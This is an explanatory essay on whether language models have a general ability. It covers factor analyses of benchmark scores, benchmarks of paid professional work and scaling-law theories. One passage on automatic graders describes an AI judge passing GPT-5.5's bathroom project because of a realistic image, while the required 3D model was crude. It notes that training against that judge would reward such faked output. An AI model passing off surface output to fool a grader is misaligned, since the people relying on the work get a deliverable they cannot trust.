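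Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point matters little, especially since Zhu based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of an earlier study. The uncertainty matters more, since the 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. With one row per base model, the fall was 24.1 points, and among 58 models with known training compute it was 16.5. The share probably falls, but we can't tell from these data by how much. Newer models are more capable, so the adjustment also removes real progress, and 59.6% isn't the "true" size of a general ability either.

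In the prediction test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average improved predictions of the non-economic benchmarks about as much, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work. Two prediction methods based on decision trees reversed the result, though they were less accurate overall. Because the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, the test doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict economic scores.

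The data support only one factor, yet several factors predict better. Both can be true because patterns too small for parallel analysis to keep can still improve a prediction. With 96 models, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it accounts for more variance than one and a half benchmarks. "One factor" here means that no second dimension is large enough to be sure of, and models could still differ in several smaller ways.

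### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI assumes a single dimension from the start. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using a formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 88%. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but the method can still compare them through a chain of overlapping models and benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

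Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. The index's accuracy is therefore some evidence of a general ability, but its existence is not. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. Some of its errors were similar across models from the same company. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

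Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had its largest positive weights on agent tasks such as OSWorld and its largest negative weights on visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

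The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models are still better at software engineering than their general index implies. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index, a smaller gap than earlier models had.

A single ability scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on graduate science, while many models do well on the science and poorly on the puzzles. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, which predicts left-out scores much better than using one. But only 6% of the cells in its table contain a score, and repeated runs identified the same four abilities only with added assumptions,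 such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The models' first component, whatever it measures, doesn't rank tasks by difficulty the way people's general intelligence would.

### Why the shares differ

Other studies have found first dimensions of quite different sizes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 openly available models and 19 reasoning tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five core benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which was also Zhu's source.

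| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | First dimension | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | Total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Total variance |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% | Total variance, gaps filled in |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | Common variance, three factors |
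| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Common variance, five factors |

The correlation between benchmarks depends heavily on the range of models sampled. Suppose every score is a model's general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. In a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models, ability might have a variance of 9, and any two benchmarks would correlate at $9/10 = 0.9$. Among similar models, with an ability variance of 1, they would correlate at only $1/2 = 0.5$, even though ability affects the scores in the same way.

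This is one reason not to conclude that AI has a stronger general factor than people. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the usual share for people, well below most of the figures for models. But a table covering several years of AI progress is a bit like a study that mixes ten-year-olds with adults, where age alone would make all the scores rise together.

The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is limited. On the five core benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise. However, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left models less room to differ on the easier tests, and each period has only seven models. The share was lower still, at 64%, for models from September 2024 onwards, but that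 figure is based on four models and four benchmarks.

Epoch AI's share is probably lower because its tests were more varied, including games, video and computer-aided design, and its scores came from many sources. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models, which could raise or lower the share. With many benchmarks, the share is close to the average correlation, so a share of one half implies an average of roughly 0.5. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives an average of 0.73 for 15 benchmarks it compared directly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

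The first component's share of the variance varies widely across narrower sets of tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a share of 95% for 23 cybersecurity tasks, but from only ten models. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzes single benchmarks, using scores on individual problems, which a lucky guess or a slip affects much more than it would affect an average. The first component accounted for 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified and 16.5% in BigCodeBench, although both test programming.

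The result also depends on how researchers prepare the scores. Zhu's 74.5% rose to 90.2% with one row per base model, 91.8% after a rescaling that stretches scores near 0 and 100%, and 94.5% with ranks instead of scores. But a similar rescaling of Kearns's data lowered the leading factor's share from 72% to 41% and raised a second factor's share to 36%.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size, because the version with the 41% share also adjusted for parameter count. But rescaling without that adjustment gave nearly the same shares, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. A simpler calculation in the same study is better evidence that size matters. After Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49%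 of the total variance.

Kearns also retained five factors, while Zhu retained one. With thousands of models, random tables have eigenvalues barely above 1, so parallel analysis can detect much smaller factors. Zhu might have retained a few more factors with 4,000 models.

### Other causes of the same pattern

A shared trend over time can produce a first component even when the benchmarks have no ability in common. Suppose release date explains half of the variance in each of 12 benchmarks, and nothing else connects them. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5, and the first component explains 54% of the variance. A company that worked on 12 unrelated skills and improved each one every year would produce this pattern.

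The real correlations are stronger than that, and they remain when researchers remove the trend over time. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation among the five core benchmarks was still 0.71 after adjusting for date, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. So some models do better across the benchmarks than others of the same age.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but that could be because their developers had more money. A company with more computing power and staff can collect better data for science, code and long documents at once, and its models can then beat a poorer rival's on every test. Epoch AI leaves open whether the first principal component of benchmark scores reflects one general ability or many abilities that developers improve in parallel.

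In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can all correlate positively without a general ability. If each test draws on a random half of a very large number of small, independent, equally important skills, any two tests will share about a quarter of all the skills. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason, since nearly all benchmarks require a model to read English, follow instructions and give an answer in the right form.

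Removing the general dimension from benchmark scores doesn't show whether models have a general ability. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 45 models on document-reading tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for each model's average on the other tasks. They take this to mean that the tasks are largely independent once model quality is removed. But a single general ability would produce the same drop, because controlling for it would remove nearly everything the tasks have in common.

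### Which models and benchmarks get counted

All these calculations treat models as separate cases, but many models are closely related. Zhu's 96 configurations come from 89 base models, and some of those share training data or methods, or descend from the same model. The top five models on Epoch AI's second component include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A strength shared by five Claude models may reflect one company's decision, so the evidence for that component is weaker than the number of models suggests.

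The choice of models also favours a general factor. Zhu's main table includes only models with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and Epoch AI calculates its index only for models with at least four. Both leave out systems that excel at Go or protein structure prediction but do nothing else. Such specialists would lower the correlations if they could be tested on the other benchmarks. So the figures describe models that companies had built to do many things.

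Benchmarks are selected too. People lose interest in a test once every model passes it, and tests that the best models do badly on attract attention. Developers in turn train for the tests that customers look at. An unfamiliar test would be more informative. Haznitrama and colleagues tried Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Models' scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But the study tested just ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

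Zhu's analysis doesn't cover image generation. The leaderboard had one multimodal benchmark, MMMU-Pro, which only tests whether a model can answer questions about images. Zhu left it out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. To find out whether the general factor extends to generating images, researchers would need to score the same models on an image generation test such as GenEval or WISE and on tests of science, code and agent work. Most dedicated image generators couldn't take those other tests, so for now only unified models could be scored on both kinds.

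## Why the models' tasks overlap with useful human work

A network trained to predict text could have become good mainly at things nobody wants, such as predicting the next token. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people do this with ordinary web text, and even small language models did much better than the people. Yet models also draft contracts, fix software and fill in forms, which people do for a living. Benchmarks of paid work don't form a separate factor in Zhu's data, so models that do well on academic tests tend to do well on these too. But that doesn't explain why models can do so much paid work in the first place.

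### Four possible causes

One cause of the overlap is the training data. Lawyers wrote the contracts in it, and programmers wrote the code and bug reports, so a model that learns to predict these documents also learns a lot about how to write them. If this is the main cause, models should be good at producing any kind of text that people have written a lot of, whether or not anyone pays for it.

Another reason for the overlap is that the interfaces already exist. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. The model can do these tasks with the same forms, databases and calendars that people use. If interfaces matter most, we should expect a model to be unable to do the parts of a job that don't involve files or screens, however much people have written about them.

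Customer demand is a third reason for the overlap. OpenAI trained Astra specifically for work settings, including practice at leaving unnecessary information out of documents. Developers also pay for replicas of workplace software for their agents to practise on. If demand is the main cause, models should be best at the work that customers will pay most for.

The last factor is how easily results can be checked. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell a good result from a bad one. Models should therefore perform well on checkable tasks even when nobody would pay for them, and less well on valuable work that only an expert can judge.

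Programming can't separate these causes, because all four favour it. Other kinds of work can.

| Work | Large written record | Done through files or screens | Many paying customers | Easy to check | Models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Contest mathematics | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | No | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
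| Graphic design for a client | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Uneven |
| Plumbing, bedside care | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly advice |

### Cases that separate the causes

Plumbers and nurses have written plenty of manuals, textbooks and forum posts. A model can use this text to explain how to replace a valve or turn a patient in bed, but it can't do either. Some of the skill is also missing from the text, because people rarely write down things like how a tight fitting feels. It is therefore hard to tell how much the model is limited by lacking a body and how much by gaps in the text.

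Taking a restaurant booking requires no physical skill and uses familiar words, but a model needs access to the booking system as well as the relevant knowledge. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimates of how much time AI would save on this task. A method that starts from a list of AI capabilities gives 80–100%. The paper's own method, which works through the job step by step, gives 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's booking system can't do much. A language model produced both estimates, but the reason for the difference is convincing.

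Answers to contest mathematics problems are easy to check, but few people pay for them. Training data alone can't explain the models' success on these problems, because DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on the data and still did poorly on the AIME before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Customer demand could still be part of the explanation, since practicing mathematics also improves programming and olympiad medals are good publicity. But a company guided mainly by demand would presumably put software first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

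Puzzle games are further from paid work. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to discover a game's rules by playing. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9%. It also reports that Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on reading printed sheet music for string quartets, compared with 0.19 for its predecessor. Neither skill has much of a market, but a program can check the answers for both. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained Astra on similar tasks, so a broader improvement in reasoning or vision could also explain these results.

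People pay for graphic design and do it with ordinary software, but no program can reliably check whether a chart is clear. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

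Developers also seem to choose tests more for how easily the results can be checked than for how many people do the work. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues matched 43 AI benchmarks to US occupations, using more than 10,000 examples from the benchmarks and figures for employment and wages. They report that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of the benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

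That comparison understates the case for the demand explanation, because the number of jobs is a poor measure of what AI companies can sell. Programmers, for example, are expensive and buy a lot of AI. A model seems able to do by itself only the work it can reach through files and screens. Within that limit, how easily the work can be checked predicts the model's strengths better than demand does.

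### Comparing models with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap by having professionals compare a model's work with a human's. It covers 44 occupations with large total pay and mostly digital tasks, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and international standards. Other professionals in the same occupation then rank the human's and the model's files without knowing which is which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

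In the first GDPval results, the graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's files as good as the human's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which can't show how often models match a professional because it compares them only with each other.

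GDPval can't show what share of all work models can do, because OpenAI selected work that suits them. It left out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication between people. The prompts also give the full context, and models did worse when OpenAI removed some of it. The typical task may also be shorter than the average suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a professional takes seven hours on average, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks. A few tasks that take weeks could account for much of the difference.

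*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 whole freelance projects, collected mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements, and each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages are 28.9 hours and $633. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

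In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models would probably do better.

Some of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. According to Brand and Burnham, the earliest agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

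EconEvals, from Wan and colleagues, gives up some realism to cover far more occupations. The US government's O*NET database divides work into 1,016 occupations and 2,087 detailed activities. The researchers searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that fit these activities and found at least 50 requests for each of 143 activities. For the other activities, they had a language model play a worker and invent requests. A second language model judges the tested model's answers against those of an older model, o3-mini.

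This costs under $1,000, compared with an estimated cost of over $500,000 for writing GDPval's tasks. Within an occupation, the two tests rank models fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The published results cover ten models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. The judge compares one model with another, which doesn't show whether either is good enough to replace a professional.

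### Why the scores disagree

APEX-Agents also tests models on tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant documents hidden among many irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of such a model.

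| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Files from 44 occupations | Work as good as a professional's | 74% | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research, data and design | Requirements met | 65% | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, law | Answers that meet a list of criteria | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
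| GDPx | 11 high-value fields | Full success or partial credit, depending on the field | 19.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Work a client would accept, as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |

The dates explain little of the spread, since the highest score is one of the oldest. Differences in what each score counts explain much more. As with the steps of a long browser task, small chances of failure add up, so a model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time meets all 20 only 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, where every piece of work behind the 65% average would have needed revision. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again found that no model met the standard for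 employees.

The kind of output matters too. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office document, while Remote Labor Index projects largely end in 3D models, video, audio or drawings. Task selection also differs. The Remote Labor Index uses a filtered sample of past freelance projects, whereas the APEX-Agents team revised tasks to make them harder for models. On GDPx, safety filters block some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks, so scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do.

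The freelance projects take people much longer than the GDPval tasks, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference in models' results. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the projects did not fall as the human working time rose. For example, a model may be unable to transcribe music that a musician could transcribe quickly, and it can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

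### From ability to value

A model can save time even if it often fails, provided that checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a professional $T$ hours, checking the model's attempt takes $R$ hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability $w$. If the professional tries the model once and redoes any failure from scratch, the expected time is

$$R + (1-w)T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $w > R/T$. With an hour of checking, GDPval's median task of 2.34 hours needs a success rate above 43%. At 74%, the professional saves about 31% of the time. On an 11.5-hour freelance project with a success rate of 15.8%, the saving is only about 7%. A professional who repairs the model's work instead of starting again may save more, while one who misses a serious fault may lose more than the time saved.

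Many people don't use AI even where it could probably help. Wan and colleagues had a language model play a worker, split each task into steps, and estimate how much time a chatbot would save. In 46.6% of occupations, the estimated savings were at least 25% for at least half the tasks. Yet 79.4% of all tasks with estimated savings that large showed little or no use in Anthropic's data on Claude. Some workers may use a different product, and nobody timed real workers to test the estimates, so this is only rough evidence of unused potential. Apart from chatbots' inherent limits, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy and proprietary systems.

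Where people do use AI, the gains can shrink before they reach a customer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Releasing software also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and deal with users. If coding takes a share $s$ of the work and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole process becomes

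$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times as fast. A 180% increase makes $k = 2.8$, and if coding is 36% of the work, the result is 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases. The match doesn't prove that this is the cause. More coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The figure for downloads suggests another limit, which is how much new software people want.

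In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A model can suggest an experiment in seconds, but running it in the laboratory still takes time. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey results are self-reported, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

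AI may also change which work people pay for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. This doesn't show that AI made the projects larger, because clients may hire freelancers for AI work when a project is already big.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right about the gap, AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in most jobs.

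The available scores support the idea that models improve faster on tasks a program can check than on tasks people must judge. In October 2025, the records were 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a program checks the answers, and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 90.2% and 15.8%. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about 60-fold on the mathematics and sevenfold on the freelance projects. The 60-fold figure is approximate because Epoch AI revised the mathematics set between the two scores. Some of the gap in improvement may come from models' weakness with 3D and audio software rather than from the difficulty of judging the work.

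OpenAI's internal tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on data science tasks rose from 30.5% to 40.9%, while the score on design tasks rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%.

But some open-ended work can become verifiable. Written proofs once needed expert graders, but developers now train models to grade them. A company can also divide a vague assignment into requirements and have a model check each one. Skills can carry over between tasks too. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved one model's scores for conversation and following instructions. Models are also improving quickly at open-ended work, with a sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in nine months. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

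The strength of this reply depends on how good automatic graders are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and adjusted it to match human decisions about older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes some of the same computer skills that the agents lack.

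The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90. Reinforcement learning often needs only a ranking, because methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same task. A grader that scores all of them too high could therefore still be useful. However, ranking different models is easier than ranking several attempts by one model. Training against this judge would also reward the faked picture whenever the judge failed to open the 3D file.

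## Whether scaling yields one general ability or many separate ones

When developers make a training run larger, many skills improve at once, without the developers choosing which. This seems to point to one underlying ability that grows with computation, but the network could also be learning thousands of unrelated skills in the same run.

### How a lower loss can bring many skills

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the scaling curve for text is

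$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.937. A model with ten times as many of each would take 100 times the computation and have a loss of 1.814.

A drop in loss as small as 0.12 can reflect many new skills, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 0.25% to 37%. The loss on that token falls by 5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005. A drop of 0.12 could therefore come from learning about 240 such skills.

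In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this idea. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the $k$-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, a network with the first $n$ skills still does badly on a share proportional to

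$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

The average loss then falls smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a small network that learned 500 logic puzzles, each treated as a separate skill and some far more common in training than others. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $a$ is the scaling exponent for parameters. If $a$ is 0.34, halving the removable part of the loss takes 7.7 times as many skills, because the skills learned later are rarer.

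The theory also predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for parameters, $a$. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, the data exponent should be $a/(1+a)$, or 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. However, when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published results in 2024, they got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, while the theory predicts 0.26 for data. So the theory explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts the exponents.

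This theory does not include a general ability. Yet if developers trained models of different sizes on the same data, each larger model would have all the skills of the smaller ones and some more. Benchmark scores would rise together, and one number, $n$, would account for nearly all the differences between models. We should therefore expect a strong general factor even from a long list of unrelated skills.

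Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's theory, also from 2023, concerns how models combine skills. Suppose a passage of text draws on four skills, and a model goes wrong on 10% of such passages. If two of these passages are joined, the result draws on eight skills, and the model goes wrong on 19% of the joined passages. Making the model ten times larger, with data to match, roughly halves the removable loss. If this also halves the error rate to 5%, the larger model goes wrong on just under 10% of the joined passages, so it handles eight skills about as well as the smaller model handled four.

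With 1,000 skills there are about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of eight, far more than any training set could contain, so the larger model must succeed on combinations it has never seen. The argument depends on two simplifications: that text mixes skills more or less at random, and that errors fall in step with the loss. On this account, a network can do many kinds of task without a single ability behind every skill, though the ability to combine skills is itself fairly general.

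### Predicting many tasks from a few numbers

A developer who wants to forecast a model's skills would ideally train a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 public models. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Roughly, the first reflected overall capability, the second mathematics and code, and the third programming in particular.

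Within a family of models trained in the same way, each component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

The slope $\theta_f$ and the starting point $\nu_f$ differ from family to family. An S-shaped function of the components predicts the score on another task. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' results to predict fairly well how GPT-4 would do on agent tasks.

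This is good evidence that models' abilities aren't independent. But a model family trained on a lot of code can turn extra compute into programming skill faster than one trained mostly on web pages, so developers' choices of data also help determine which skills grow.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether scaling closes the gaps between fields. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, and compared the error in one field with the error in a baseline field as compute $F$ grew:

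$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{field}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ reflects the size of the initial gap. A negative $\Delta\beta$ means the gap is closing, and a positive one means it is widening.

On one dataset, the loss started at 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and mathematics questions. With 100 times the compute, the losses were 1.61 and 1.56. The ratio fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes $\Delta\beta$ about −0.05. The gaps between other academic subjects also narrowed, though on another dataset the loss on humanities questions was still 12% higher at the end.

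As compute grew, some varieties of English caught up with American English, some fell further behind and others kept the same distance. Varieties with more speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across the three datasets. Held and colleagues compared only eleven varieties, but the pattern suggests that scaling helps most where the training data already contain plenty of relevant text. Michaud's theory predicts the same, since a rarer variety supplies fewer examples of its own words and phrasing. All these models were tiny by current standards, so a gap that persisted among them could still close in a much larger one.

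### Several kinds of data in one network

Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta extended the scaling curve to mixed data in 2023, using text, code, images, speech and molecules written as strings. If $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of two models that each learned one kind of data, the loss of a joint model is

$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i + D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

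$C_{ij}$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much they compete for room in the network and for training. These terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, while $C_{ij}$ stays the same, so two kinds of data that hurt each other in a small model can help each other in a large one.

For example, suppose $C_{ij}$ is 0.10, the competition for room is 0.20 at one billion parameters, and its exponent is 0.3. With ample data, joint training hurts below about ten billion parameters and helps above that. Aghajanyan and colleagues used their fitted law to predict when speech and text would start to help each other. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on both, and it beat the corresponding single-purpose models.

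The law allows for two kinds of data to help each other, but it has a separate $C_{ij}$ for each pair, and the fitted values differed a good deal. If one ability served every kind of data equally, we would expect the values to be more alike. The formula also averages the two losses, so a joint model can have a lower average loss than separate models even if it does worse on one of the tasks.

In 2025, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models from scratch on text and images. Models that took in image patches directly did at least as well as models with a separate image encoder, and their loss fell with compute at about the usual rate for text. They did better still when built as mixtures of experts, in which some sub-networks came to specialise in images and others in text. A shared network can therefore scale well even when its parts specialise. These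 models took images only as input, so the results don't show whether generating images would scale the same way.

### Two explanations and what they predict

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

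The best argument for shared ability is that a network has limited capacity, so training should favour skills that lower the loss in many fields over those that help in only one. These widely useful skills include following an argument, keeping track of who did what and noticing a contradiction. As Burnham points out, early language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

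Supporters of separate training can reply that web text already contained examples of those tasks, such as translations and summaries. Their strongest argument is that money explains the correlations, since a rich company can buy good data for every field and one large network has the capacity to learn from all of it. Burnham cites AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, as an example from an earlier contingent period. A product that could also play chess, translate and write code might look like a general mind to its users even if its developers had added each skill separately.

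A simple formula helps to compare the two explanations. Let a model's skill in field $i$ be

$$s_i = \lambda g + c_i,$$

where $g$ is a shared ability, $\lambda$ is how much the field depends on it, and $c_i$ is what the model gained from training on that field in particular. If the shared-ability explanation is right, $\lambda g$ is most of the total. If the separate-training explanation is right, $c_i$ is.

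| Situation | If ability is shared | If training is separate |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar test | Better models do better from the start | All models do badly until developers train on similar tasks |
| A field that developers neglect | Improves along with the rest | Stalls |
| Buying training data for one field | Raises other fields too | Raises only that field |
| Spending slows | All fields slow together | Fields that lose their funding stall first |

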